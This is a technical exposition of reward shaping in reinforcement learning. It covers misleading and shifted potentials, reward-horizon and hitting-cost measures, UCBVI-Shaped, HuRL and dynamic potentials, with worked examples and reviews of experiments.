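A misleading potential starts the table from wrong values, which the learner then has to correct through experience. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The good door leads to a corridor whose only exit ends the episode with a reward of 1. The bad door leads to a room whose only exit gives nothing. With γ = 0.9, the good door is worth 0.9 and the bad door 0. The learner starts from zero, has a learning rate of 0.1 and chooses at random in 5% of episodes.

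| Potential | Episodes until the learner prefers the good door |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 4 |
| 10 for the worthless room | about 90 |
| −10 for the corridor | about 1,400 |

If the room's potential is too high, the learner keeps going there, and each visit removes a tenth of the error. If the corridor's potential is too low, the first visit lowers the value of the good door to −0.9. After that, the learner returns only by random choice, about once in 40 episodes, and it needs 36 more visits before the good door looks better. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount without changing the optimal policy.

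Overestimates therefore tend to be safer than underestimates, because they make the learner visit the states where it can discover the error. Wiewiora likewise warns that low starting values can lead to exponential learning times. A similar rule applies to R-max, an algorithm that assumes rarely tried actions lead to the highest possible value. According to Grześ, who cites Asmuth and colleagues, R-max keeps its optimistic exploration if the potential is nowhere below V*.

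### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't change which states the designer prefers. It lowers the shaped return of every run that ends in a terminal state by that constant, so policies keep their ranking. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) also show this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, then test such shifts with PPO. The added constant still changes learning, because the equivalent unshaped learner starts with all its Q-values higher or lower.

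Müller and Kudenko calculate which constant helps. They want the first update to raise the entry for a move to a higher potential and lower it for a move to a lower one. If the task gives a reward r on every ordinary step, the entry rises when

r + F > (1 − γ)Q_init

Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential adds b to the reward for every move that doesn't end the episode. With b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, the task reward and the starting value cancel, so only the sign of F matters. For a step reward of −1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a table that starts at zero, b is 1 and the potential drops by 20. The equivalent unshaped learner then starts at Φ − 20. This is a sensible first estimate because −20 is the return of an agent that wanders forever.

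They tested this on a grid with three starting values, −1, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.95. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the formula gave b = −0.05, 0 and 0.05. For each starting value, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The potential was based on the true distance to the goal, but performance did not improve when b was off by even 0.05 per step.

With a reward of −1 per step, the matching b again did best, but some of the five runs converged very quickly and others did not converge at all. Because the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the shift by −20 adds 20 to the last reward, both at the goal and wherever the 250-step limit stops the agent. Some learners kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had hit the step limit. With enough random exploration, they would eventually have found the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko conclude that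 the shift is less useful when episodes are short or when the task depends on which terminal state the agent reaches.

They also tried the shift with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, over ten training runs per setting. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step, the formula gives b close to 1. That value produced the best policies, and only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, which gives a reward of 1 for every step that a pole stays up, the formula gives b of about −1. Any b of zero or less beat training without shaping, while positive values left performance close to zero. The Cart Pole result supports the sign of the correction but provides little evidence about its size.

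A constant cannot fix every wrong signal. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps to the goal, with γ = 0.95. Once the potential passes about 0.4, discounting takes away more than each step adds, so every correct step gets a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially, by the same factor at each step. Correct steps then get a positive shaping reward as long as that factor is above 1/0.95. On this grid, that requires the potential to grow about twelvefold in total, and they used a base of 32.

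Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, found that adding a constant to the rewards also works like changing the starting values, with a negative constant encouraging exploration and a positive one encouraging the learner to stay with what it knows. Müller and Kudenko object that the argument leaves out terminal states, where such a constant can change the optimal policy. The link with exploration probably explains why the Q-learners in Sowerby and Zhou's *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) learned faster from a penalty for every step than from a reward at the goal. If the Q-table starts at zero, a penalty makes each action the learner tries look worse than the untried ones, so it tries them all.

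### How far ahead the learner has to look

Starting values explain what a potential does to one algorithm. A designer would also like a measure of how informative a reward is, to compare potentials before training. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before the rewards show which first action was best. More precisely, a task has reward horizon H if two conditions hold in every state that the optimal policy can reach:

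- Finding the best plan for the next H steps also gives the right first action for the whole task, up to a chosen probability of error.
- The random variation in returns is not too large compared with the difference between the best plan and its competitors.

Their learning algorithm tries every H-step plan from a state equally often, keeps the first action of the plan with the best average, and moves on to the next state. Its learning time depends on the number of states that matter for the optimal policy, not the total number of states, and grows exponentially with H. For Sorg and colleagues' bird, which could need eight steps to reach its next reward, five actions give 5⁸ = 390,625 possible plans. With V* as the potential, the reward horizon would be one, leaving only five plans to compare.

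Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that takes about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping reward that already worked well and varied only how often the learner received it. The table shows the first episode in which the walker covered 11 metres, averaged over ten experiments.

| Shaping reward arrives | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- |
| After every action | 1,400 |
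| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Shortening the delay from 15 actions to one cut learning time by a factor of about three, far less than if learning time grew exponentially with the delay. Q-learning doesn't test every plan separately, so the exponential growth is specific to Laud and DeJong's own algorithm and may not apply to others.

### At most a factor of two

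Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, report a much less encouraging result for potentials. They study learners that maximise average reward per step, without discounting. They measure learning by regret, the reward lost compared with always acting optimally. Their main example is UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible models of the environment and acts as if the most favourable one were true.

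Earlier bounds on its regret used the diameter of the environment, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. The diameter ignores rewards completely, so it cannot distinguish a good reward function from a bad one. Dai and Walter replace each step on the journey by the reward lost on it, meaning the highest possible reward minus the reward received. The cost of the most expensive journey, when the agent takes the cheapest route, is the maximum expected hitting cost κ. With S states, A actions and T steps, and rewards of at most 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

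34 max(1, κ) S √(A T log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the paper's example, state 1 gives a reward of 0.89 per step, state 2 gives 0.90, and the highest possible reward is 1. In each state, one action stays and the other switches with probability 0.05, so switching takes 20 steps on average. The expected total shortfall from the highest reward is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 when going from state 1 to state 2, and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 when going back. κ is the larger of the two, 2.2. A potential of 0.1 for state 2 lowers the first shortfall by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, so both become 2.1 and κ falls to 2.1.

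The potential also makes the immediate rewards informative. In state 1, trying to switch gives 0.895 and staying gives 0.89, while in state 2 staying is better by the same margin. The reward horizon drops from two steps to one, but κ falls by less than 5%. The two measures can therefore give different estimates of how much a potential helps.

Dai and Walter prove that a potential can at most halve or double κ, provided that κ is finite and the best average reward is below the maximum. For the two states with the highest-cost journey between them, a potential lowers the cost in one direction and raises it by the same amount in the other, so the round-trip cost doesn't change. The round-trip cost is at least the original κ, and the larger of the two one-way costs is at least half the round-trip cost, so κ cannot fall by more than half. Removing a potential is also a form of shaping, so it too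 can at most halve κ, which means that adding a potential can at most double it.

This limits how far a potential can improve the bound, but actual regret may change by more or less. The analysis also requires the shaped rewards to stay within the original range, which a designer may be unable to ensure without knowing the environment. Dai and Walter acknowledge that a simple ε-greedy learner may gain much more from a hint than UCRL2, which already explores systematically. Changing how the algorithm uses the hint can also help. For example, UCBVI-Shaped builds an approximate value function into its exploration bonuses.

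More recent measures take the learner into account. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that their measure of task difficulty accurately predicted how shaping changed the amount of experience PPO and DQN needed. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores a reward by how strongly it favours better actions under the learner's current policy, so the same reward can become more or less informative during training. This score requires a good reference policy. Devidze notes that a useful measure must predict learning speed and be simple enough for an algorithm to optimise.

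### Potentials from simplified tasks

A designer can solve a simpler version of the task and use its optimal values as the potential, rather than guessing V*. Canonaco and colleagues (revised 2025) show how the quality of this approximation affects value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. If the potential brings the starting values ten times closer to V*, value iteration needs about 22 fewer rounds to guarantee a given accuracy at γ = 0.9, and 229 fewer at γ = 0.99.

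Canonaco and colleagues compared their single Q-learner with the method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023), which also takes potentials from simplified tasks but trains a second learner to remove any bias from the time limit. In a maze of eight rooms, the single Q-learner did better. Cipollone and colleagues bound the loss from a poor simplification by 2N(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)², where N is the number of simplified states and ε and ν measure the simplification's errors. With eight rooms as the simplified states and γ = 0.9, the errors are multiplied by 1,600, so the bound is of little use unless they are tiny.

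They left the potential in place when time ran out and proved that this preserves the ranking of policies that reach the goal in time. A policy that never reaches the goal can still score higher than one that does, as in the three-step chain with a potential of 1.5. This cannot happen if the only reward is 1 at the goal and no potential exceeds 1, because the potential left when time runs out is then always worth less than reaching the goal.

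Canonaco and colleagues also trained DQN on three Atari games, with ten runs for each method. They applied shaping to a simple network that took the game's memory as input, and compared it with the same network without shaping and with a convolutional network that learned from the screen.

| Game | Simplified version | Result with shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | An empty road, 177 states | Learned faster than without shaping, but ended below the convolutional network |
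| Q*bert | No enemies, about 1.17 million states | Matched the convolutional network with about a quarter of the experience |
| Venture | Only finding the rooms, about 107,000 states | Best of the three by a wide margin |

The comparison with the convolutional network is uneven, because the shaped network gets positions and scores from the game's memory, while the convolutional network has to work them out from images. The comparison with the unshaped network is fairer. As the reward horizon would suggest, shaping helped most in Venture, where an agent needs a long sequence of actions to get any reward. But the simplifications also differed in quality between games, and three games are too few to tell the two explanations apart. Canonaco and colleagues used no shaping inside Venture's treasure rooms, because the best path there depends on where the monsters are, and a potential that ignored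 them made the learner worse.

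## Two algorithms that use an approximate value function as guidance

A potential affects learning only through the rewards the learner receives. Even when the designer has a good estimate of V*, the learner still has to explore unpromising states and plan as far ahead as before. UCBVI-Shaped, by contrast, uses the estimate to decide which parts of an environment to stop exploring, and heuristic-guided reinforcement learning uses it to reduce how far ahead the agent plans. Unlike potential-based shaping, neither algorithm keeps the optimal policy for every possible estimate.

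### Optimistic exploration

UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, works in environments with finitely many states and episodes of H steps. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from everything the agent has seen so far. It then adds a bonus to the reward of each action in each state and computes the best policy for the resulting model. In the basic version, the bonus is roughly H/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

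The bonus makes the estimates optimistic, meaning that with high probability no action's estimated value is below its true value. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so if that estimate is too high, the agent collects the data that correct it, as with optimistic starting values. But every state looks attractive until the agent has visited it often enough, so an agent that starts in the middle of a maze explores both halves, even if its designer knows that the goal is on the left.

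Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, give this algorithm a heuristic Ṽ, an estimate of the optimal value of each state. They assume that some number β of at least 1 satisfies V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. They also assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent knows the reward function, and that each state belongs to a single time step, so the same square at step 3 and at step 5 counts as two states. Each episode of UCBVI-Shaped then goes as follows:

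1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts.
2. Give each action a bonus of roughly βṼ/√N, using the heuristic values of the states it may lead to.
3. Working backwards from the last step, estimate each action's value as its reward, plus its bonus, plus the average estimated value of the next state. No estimate may exceed H.
4. Set each state's value to the highest estimate among its actions or to βṼ(s), whichever is lower.
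5. Run the episode, always taking the action with the highest estimate.

Steps 2 and 4 are the changes to UCBVI. The exact bonus is

b(s, a) = 16β √( E[Ṽ(s′)²] ln(2SA/δ) / N ) + 12β Ṽmax ln(2SAt/δ) / N

with an upper limit of 2βṼmax. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the number of the episode, δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, and Ṽmax is the largest heuristic value. The average E is over the next states that the agent has seen.

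The heuristic's influence on the bonus fades without a schedule. After 10,000 tries, the main part of the bonus is a hundredth of its size after one try, and it shrinks fastest where the agent goes most often. The cap in step 4 never fades, but it does no harm as long as βṼ is at least V*, because it removes only values too high for the state to have.

Gupta and colleagues used a misleading heuristic to compare UCBVI-Shaped with an agent that adds Ṽ to the reward at full strength throughout. The agent with the constant bonus got stuck in a poor spot, while UCBVI-Shaped reached the goal. The comparison did not include potential-based shaping, so it provides little evidence about whether a fading bonus is better than a potential.

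### Ruling out half a corridor

The cap also reduces the agent's need to explore. Suppose an agent starts in a long corridor, ten steps to the right of the goal. An episode lasts 30 steps, and the agent receives 1 for each step it spends at the goal. Going straight to the goal earns 20. Stepping right first wastes two steps, so the agent can then earn at most 18.

Suppose also that the heuristic is exactly right, but the designer doesn't know this and chooses β with some caution. With β = 1.1, the cap on the state to the right is 1.1 × 18 = 19.8. This is below 20, so stepping right cannot be the best action, and the agent can ignore everything on that side. With β = 1.5, the cap is 27, so stepping right could still be best. If the agent keeps going right, the cap rules out another step only after eight steps, when turning back is worth 4 and the cap on the next state is 3. In this example,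 modest caution about a perfect heuristic therefore removes most of its benefit.

The agent doesn't know V*, but its estimate for the best action is never below it. Once the bonus for a bad action is small enough, the estimate for that action drops below the estimate for the best one, and the agent stops taking it. If the gap between V*(s) and the bad action's capped value is Δ, the agent takes that action at most

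8192 β² Ṽmax² ln(2SAt/δ) / Δ²

times. In the corridor with β = 1.1, the gap is 0.2 and Ṽmax is 20. With 1,000 states, two actions and δ = 0.1, the formula permits about three billion tries. It shows how the number of tries depends on β and Δ, but its constant is far too large to predict anything. For their own experiments, Gupta and colleagues replaced the bonus with 0.1Ṽ/√N.

### The regret bound

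The bound on regret over T episodes has two parts. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, the part that dominates in the long run is

H × βṼmax × √( S_left × A × T × log factor )

where S_left is the number of states that the agent can reach without taking an action that the cap rules out. Since the total grows with √T, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√T. If the heuristic rules out half of the states, the agent reaches the same average loss in half as many episodes.

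The factor H × βṼmax replaces the H² in a textbook bound for UCBVI. The improvement is large if an episode's total reward is at most 1, but very small if the agent can earn 1 on nearly every step. In the corridor with β = 1.1, the new factor is 30 × 22 = 660, compared with 900 for H². A more refined version of UCBVI already has a bound proportional to H√(SAT), so relative to that version, most of the gain must come from the states that the agent can ignore.

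The rest of the bound is the cost of finding out which actions to drop:

β²Ṽmax² × √(HB) × log factor × min( √(SA)/Δ, βṼmax√(HB)/Δ² )

B is the number of bad actions at the boundary, which lead out of the remaining states. In the corridor, these are the steps to the right from the starting square. The part of the bound that depends on B grows only with the logarithm of T. In the version with Δ², it also barely depends on how many states lie beyond the boundary, so a designer gains the most when they can block one entrance to a huge region. The bound holds for every Δ. With a smaller Δ, more actions count as bad, but each is harder to detect.

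### Mazes with one corridor and two

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in an open 8-by-8 grid, a single corridor in a 10-by-10 grid, and a double corridor in a 10-by-20 grid. In the double corridor, the agent starts in the middle and everything to the right is irrelevant. They made the heuristic by multiplying V* in each state by a random factor, at two noise levels (β = 1.5 and β = 1.9), and averaged three runs.

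UCBVI-Shaped had the lowest regret in all three mazes. The version with only the cap usually came next, followed by the version with only the scaled bonus and then plain UCBVI, so the cap seems to matter more than the scaled bonus. The gain was largest in the double corridor and much smaller in the single one, where all exploration leads towards the goal. This fits the theory, since a heuristic can't save much exploration when there is little to rule out.

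Errors in the heuristic mattered more when few paths led to the goal. In the open grid, errors made little difference until the heuristic was very bad, probably because the agent could go around a square with a low value. In the corridors, errors along the only path slowed learning considerably.

These experiments do not quite meet the assumption behind the bound. The random factors range from 0.5 to 1.5 at the level labelled 1.5, so if the cap uses the same β, it can be as low as 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times V*. At the level labelled 1.9 they range from 0.1 to 1.9, and the cap can be as low as 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 times V*. A cap that is too low even helps on the irrelevant side of the double corridor, because the agent leaves sooner. Gupta and colleagues also added random noise with a variance of up to 1 to the heuristic in a corridor. Regret rose with the noise, but the agent still did better than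 without shaping. This is a mild test, because a corridor has no competing route that a low cap could favour.

### When the cap is too low

The same error is much more serious when there is a competing route. Suppose the agent must choose between a north door, which leads to a room worth 0.9, and a south door, which leads to a room worth 0.8. The heuristic values the north room at only 0.5, so with β = 1.5 its cap is 0.75. The heuristic correctly values the south room at 0.8, so its cap is 1.2.

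At first the bonuses are large and the agent tries both doors. As the bonuses shrink, its estimate for the north door falls to 0.75 and its estimate for the south door to 0.8. From then on it takes the south door in almost every episode and loses 0.1 each time, or about 1,000 over 10,000 episodes. Returning to the north room doesn't help, because the estimate is capped at 0.75 however much reward the agent finds there. A potential with the same error would only delay a tabular Q-learner.

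The claim that UCBVI-Shaped keeps its long-run performance therefore depends entirely on βṼ being high enough. A designer can make β larger to be safe, but the corridor example shows the drawback of doing so. The assumption also has to hold in every state. If the heuristic is within 10% of V* in 999 states but only a tenth of V* in the last one, β has to be 10 everywhere.

Gupta and colleagues propose learning β during training. The designer supplies several candidates, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Before each episode, the program draws one at random and runs UCBVI-Shaped with it. Afterwards, it shifts probability towards candidates that lead to high returns. In the two-door example, β = 1.5 gives returns of about 0.8. With β = 2, the north room's cap is 1, so the agent settles on the north door and gets 0.9.

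If the largest candidate satisfies the assumption, the expected regret still grows only as √T. The best candidate alone would have a bound of C√T, but the bound for learning β among n candidates is about C²√(nT), which is 100 times larger when C = 50 and n = 4. In the experiments, however, the agent did about as well as with a known β, and fell behind only as β increased.

All of this requires a table with a count for every state and action. For larger problems, Gupta and colleagues tried replacing the counts with the prediction error of a neural network, which tends to be high in unfamiliar states. With only the scaled bonus, this version learned considerably more slowly than the one with exact counts. They note that the method may behave quite differently with function approximation.

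### Advice that may be wrong

The two doors raise the question of whether an algorithm can benefit from good estimates and still recover from bad ones. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, show that it can, with a tradeoff. Their learner receives a predicted Q-value for every action in every state. They count this advice as good if the prediction for the best action in each state is never below its true value. The regret bound then depends mainly on the number of predictions that could mislead the learner, such as a prediction for a bad action that is at least as high as the best action's true value. Without advice, the bound depends on the total number of state-action pairs.

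Advice can be right about every action but one and still not help the learner find the best action. Suppose one action is worth 1, all the others are worth 0.9, and the advice predicts 0.9 for every action. The only wrong prediction is for the best action, so the learner has to explore as if it had no advice. If the only wrong prediction is for a bad action instead, the learner only has to check that action.

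To protect against bad advice, the learner spends some time exploring without relying on it. In the simplest case, with a single state, the designer chooses a share ρ of all the steps for this phase. Afterwards the learner follows the advice but adjusts any prediction that its own data contradict. Leaving out factors for the horizon and logarithms, the bounds are:

- for any advice: √(SAT/ρ)
- for good advice: √(ρSAT) + √(T × number of misleading predictions)

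With ρ = 0.01, the √(ρSAT) term is a tenth of its value at ρ = 1, and the bound for bad advice is ten times larger. Both bounds still grow with √T, so the average loss approaches zero even if all the advice is wrong. In the two-door example, this learner would eventually discover that the north room is worth 0.9. However, Gupta and colleagues point out that this kind of advice mainly reduces the number of actions to consider in each state, while their cap can remove whole regions from the search.

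### Planning over a shorter horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the estimate to reduce how far ahead the agent has to look. Their method, HuRL, works with existing algorithms, including those that train neural networks. It needs a heuristic h and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1, and it changes both the reward and the discount factor:

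new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

A share 1 − λ of the next state's value then comes from the heuristic, and the agent learns only the remaining share λ. It is as if each step had probability 1 − λ of ending the task, with the heuristic value of the state reached as the final reward. The task is unchanged when λ = 1, while at λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that.

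A discount factor of γ corresponds to looking about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Choosing λ = 0.95 lowers the discount factor to about 0.94 and the horizon to about 17 steps. The heuristic stands in for the rewards beyond this shorter horizon, much as a potential at the planning horizon could for Sorg and colleagues' bird.

HuRL is closely related to potential-based shaping. It has the same optimal policies as a learner that receives the shaping reward γh(s′) − h(s) but discounts by λγ. The 1999 theorem requires the shaping reward and the learner to use the same discount factor, so it does not apply when λ is below 1.

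An inaccurate heuristic can keep the agent from reaching the goal. In the chain with states s0, s1 and the goal, γ is 0.9 and V* is 0.9 at s0 and 1 at s1. With λ = 0.5 and an exact heuristic, every state keeps its optimal value, and the agent goes to the goal. But if the heuristic for s0 is 3 instead of 0.9, going back from s1 to s0 immediately earns 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, more than reaching the goal earns, so the agent goes back and forth forever. Going to the goal becomes better again once λ exceeds about 0.9.

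### Regret and bias

Cheng and colleagues split the loss of any policy into two parts. Let W* and Wπ be the values of the reshaped task under its own optimal policy and under the agent's policy π. The loss V* − Vπ from the starting state is the sum of

regret = λ [W*(start) − Wπ(start)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [W*(s) − Wπ(s)]

bias = V*(start) − W*(start) + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [h(s′) − W*(s′)]

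where the averages are over the states that the agent visits and the states that follow them, with later visits discounted. Regret measures how far the agent is from solving the reshaped task. Bias comes from solving that task instead of the original one. In the chain with the inflated heuristic, an agent that loops from s0 solves the reshaped task perfectly, so it has no regret and a bias of 0.9, the entire value that it could have earned.

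A small λ makes the reshaped task easier, so the agent can reduce its regret with less experience, but it gives errors in the heuristic more weight. The regret is averaged over the states the agent visits, so the learning algorithm has to find good actions in all of them, as Q-learning and similar methods do. With λ = 0, an algorithm that optimized only the value of the starting state would learn a good action only for that state.

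Adding a constant to h changes neither part, so only differences in h between states matter. If some constant shift brings h within ε of V* in every state, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this is about 35ε with λ = 0.95 and about 2,550ε with λ = 0.5. Values in such a task range from 0 to 100, so the second bound is useful only if the heuristic is nearly perfect.

Overestimates are a large part of the problem, because the agent goes where they are and may stay there. Cheng and colleagues therefore define an improvable heuristic, which satisfies

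h(s) ≤ the largest value of r + γ × average h(s′) over all actions

in every state. In other words, looking one step ahead never reveals that the heuristic was too high. The true value function of any policy is improvable, however bad the policy, and so is a heuristic of zero if no reward is negative. The condition is stricter than never exceeding V*. In the chain, values of 0.5 for s0 and 0.4 for s1 are both too low, but the only move from s0 supports a value of just 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

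If the heuristic h is improvable, the bias depends only on how much h underestimates V* along the optimal policy's path. If h is never more than 1 below V* on that path, the bias for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 is at most 0.83, compared with 35 from the general bound.

An improvable heuristic can still be a poor guide. Cheng and colleagues give an example with ten states in a row, in which the best policy always moves right. They compared two improvable heuristics, the value function of a short-sighted policy and that of a policy that moves at random. The short-sighted policy earns more reward from the starting state, but with λ = 0.5 its values led to a suboptimal policy. The random policy's values led to the optimal one because they rose and fell in roughly the same places as V*.

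### A schedule that restores the original task

To remove the bias, Cheng and colleagues raise λ towards 1 during training. The agent begins with a short horizon and a lot of guidance, and ends with the original reward and discount factor. In the ten-state example, even the poor heuristic led to the optimal policy once λ had risen far enough. Unlike the bonus in UCBVI-Shaped, this guidance fades at the same rate in every state, including those the agent has hardly visited.

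They tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control. In Sparse Reacher, where a robot arm receives −1 per step until it reaches a target, they based the heuristic on the distance to the target. For the other four tasks they saved 50 policies from an earlier SAC training run, collected about 500,000 transitions with them, and trained a network to predict the returns. The agents in those four tasks also began by imitating the saved data. Each result comes from 30 runs.

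SAC alone struggled with Sparse Reacher, while HuRL solved it quickly. HuRL also learned faster in the other tasks, though the gain was small in HalfCheetah and the agent in Swimmer may have settled on a worse policy. A heuristic of zero, which only shortens the horizon, did not improve on SAC with imitation, so the learned values did help.

The schedules that worked best are more surprising. The horizons in the table follow from the discount factors.

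| Task | Original horizon in steps | Starting λ | Horizon at the start | λ during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse Reacher | 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | stayed at 0.5 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 0.95 | 20 | stayed at 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 0.99 | 50 | stayed at 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 1,000 | 0.95 | 20 | rose to 1 |
| Humanoid | 100 | 0.9 | 9 | rose to 1 |

In three of the five tasks, the agent never returned to the original task. Its good results there show that the reshaped task was close enough to be useful, but they don't test the schedule meant to remove the bias. The selection method may have contributed, because Cheng and colleagues chose the settings with the largest area under the learning curve, which rewards fast early progress as well as a good final policy. In a separate test in Hopper, keeping λ constant at values above 0.98 made performance worse, which supports their explanation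 that the shorter horizon helped.

SAC with potential-based shaping, using the same heuristics, did even worse than SAC with the task reward. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to shaping changing the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive. By contrast, HuRL keeps all values within the possible range of returns if h lies within that range. However, the comparison favored HuRL, because they tuned its schedule for each robot but ran potential-based shaping with the settings they had chosen for SAC on the task reward.

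HuRL was also tested with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels change between episodes. All the games used the same schedule, which returned to the original task about halfway through training. HuRL did better than PPO alone in half of the games and roughly matched it in most of the others. These results are better evidence for the full method than those from the robot tasks, though the heuristics again came from agents already trained on the same games.

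### Too high or too low

Both algorithms work best when the heuristic equals V*, but they tolerate opposite errors.

| | UCBVI-Shaped | HuRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition on the heuristic | At least V*/β in every state | Preferably improvable, so never above V* |
| Most harmful error | Too low on the best route | Too high in a state the agent can keep visiting |
| Harmless change | Multiplying by a constant and adjusting β | Adding a constant |
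| Recovery from a bad heuristic | None if the cap stays too low | Possible once λ reaches 1 |
| Kind of learner | Table with visit counts | Table or neural network |

In a maze where the agent earns 1 for each step at the goal, a heuristic can estimate value from the straight-line distance to the goal. A straight line is never longer than the real path, so this heuristic is never too low, and UCBVI-Shaped can use it with β = 1. The heuristic gives a high value to a dead end just behind the goal's wall, so the agent wastes time there until it has visited often enough to learn that the wall has no opening. In HuRL with a small λ, the agent can earn more by staying in the dead end than by taking the long way round, and more data doesn't change that until λ rises.

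A mediocre operator's records instead suit HuRL better, because they yield values that are too low. HuRL tolerates such values well if they still increase along the best route, whereas UCBVI-Shaped would need a large β and could then rule out very little. Cheng and colleagues remark that their preference for low estimates is the opposite of the usual rule in planning, where search methods such as A* need a heuristic that never underestimates what is achievable.

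Their theory suggests building heuristics with methods that deliberately give low values to states with little data. A simple attempt at this in the robot tasks did slightly better than the ordinary learned heuristic in HalfCheetah and worse in Humanoid and Swimmer. The attempt did not satisfy the formal condition, so the idea remains largely untested. They also suggest adapting λ to the quality of the heuristic, since a fixed schedule can keep a bad heuristic in place for too long.

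Designing potentials by hand is difficult, so *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) considers learning them from past data, which may come from other policies or human operators. Such data are confounded when an unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and the results. For example, drivers may brake whenever they see ice, while the log contains the braking and the accidents but not the ice. A value function fitted to that log would make braking look dangerous, and a designer who used it to set the caps in UCBVI-Shaped could teach the car to avoid braking permanently.

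## Potentials that change during training

A designer who learns a potential from data will usually want to correct it as more data come in, but the proof for fixed potentials doesn't cover potentials that change. Laud wrote in 2004 that the potential must converge before the agent can, and most programs that learned a potential during training ensured this. A program by Grześ and Kudenko did not, but its agent still learned an optimal policy.

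Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, explained why. Let Φₖ be the version of the potential in force when the agent is in its k-th state. The shaping reward for the next move is then

F = γΦₖ₊₁(next state) − Φₖ(current state)

The program looks up a state's potential once, when the agent arrives. It adds γ times that value to the reward for arriving and subtracts the value itself from the reward for leaving. The sum telescopes as before, and only −Φ₀(start) remains. At any time t, the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, t), so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount. Terminal states need a potential of zero in every version of the potential function. In an endless task, the potentials must also stay bounded over time.

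### Matched and mismatched versions

Suppose an agent goes from A to B to C and then to the goal, with γ = 0.9, and the program revises the potential once during each move. The potential of A is 1. The potential of B rises from 1 to 2 during the move to B, and the potential of C rises from 3 to 4 during the move to C. A matched program uses the revised potential of the state the agent arrives in, while a mismatched program calculates the whole shaping reward with the old potentials and then switches to the new ones.

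| Move | Potential on leaving | Potential on arriving: old, revised | F, matched | F, mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 1 | 1, 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| B to C | 2 | 3, 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| C to goal | 4 | 0, 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Discounted total | | | −1 | −2.71 |

The matched total is minus the potential of A, as the theorem requires. The mismatched total is lower by 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71, because the agent loses 2 for leaving B after receiving credit for only 1 on arrival, and the same happens at C. Another route from A, through states whose potentials don't change, would have a total of −1 in both programs. The mismatched learner therefore avoids the route through B and C unless its task return is more than 1.71 higher than the other route's.

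The same mistake can happen when a designer fades out a hint by multiplying the shaping reward from a fixed potential by a weight w that shrinks during training. Bahrpeyma points out that the weight has to go inside the difference, as γwₖ₊₁Φ(next state) − wₖΦ(current state). In the chain with a potential of 0.5 at s1, suppose the weight is 1 when the agent enters s1 and 0.8 when it goes back to s0. With the weight outside, the agent earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.09 from the loop. With the weight inside, it earns nothing. If the weight changes only between episodes, the two formulas agree, because each episode has a single weight.

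Devlin and Kudenko tested their result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received −1 per step and 100 at the goal, and every state it entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the potential was drawn between 0 and the distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the Q-learners in both versions learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than without shaping.

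This test is milder than it sounds because the potentials, though they never settled, had fixed averages of 25 for every state in the first version and about half the distance to the goal in the second. For a learner with one table entry per position and action, they act much like a fixed potential with a lot of noise. A potential that drifts in one direction throughout training would be a harder test.

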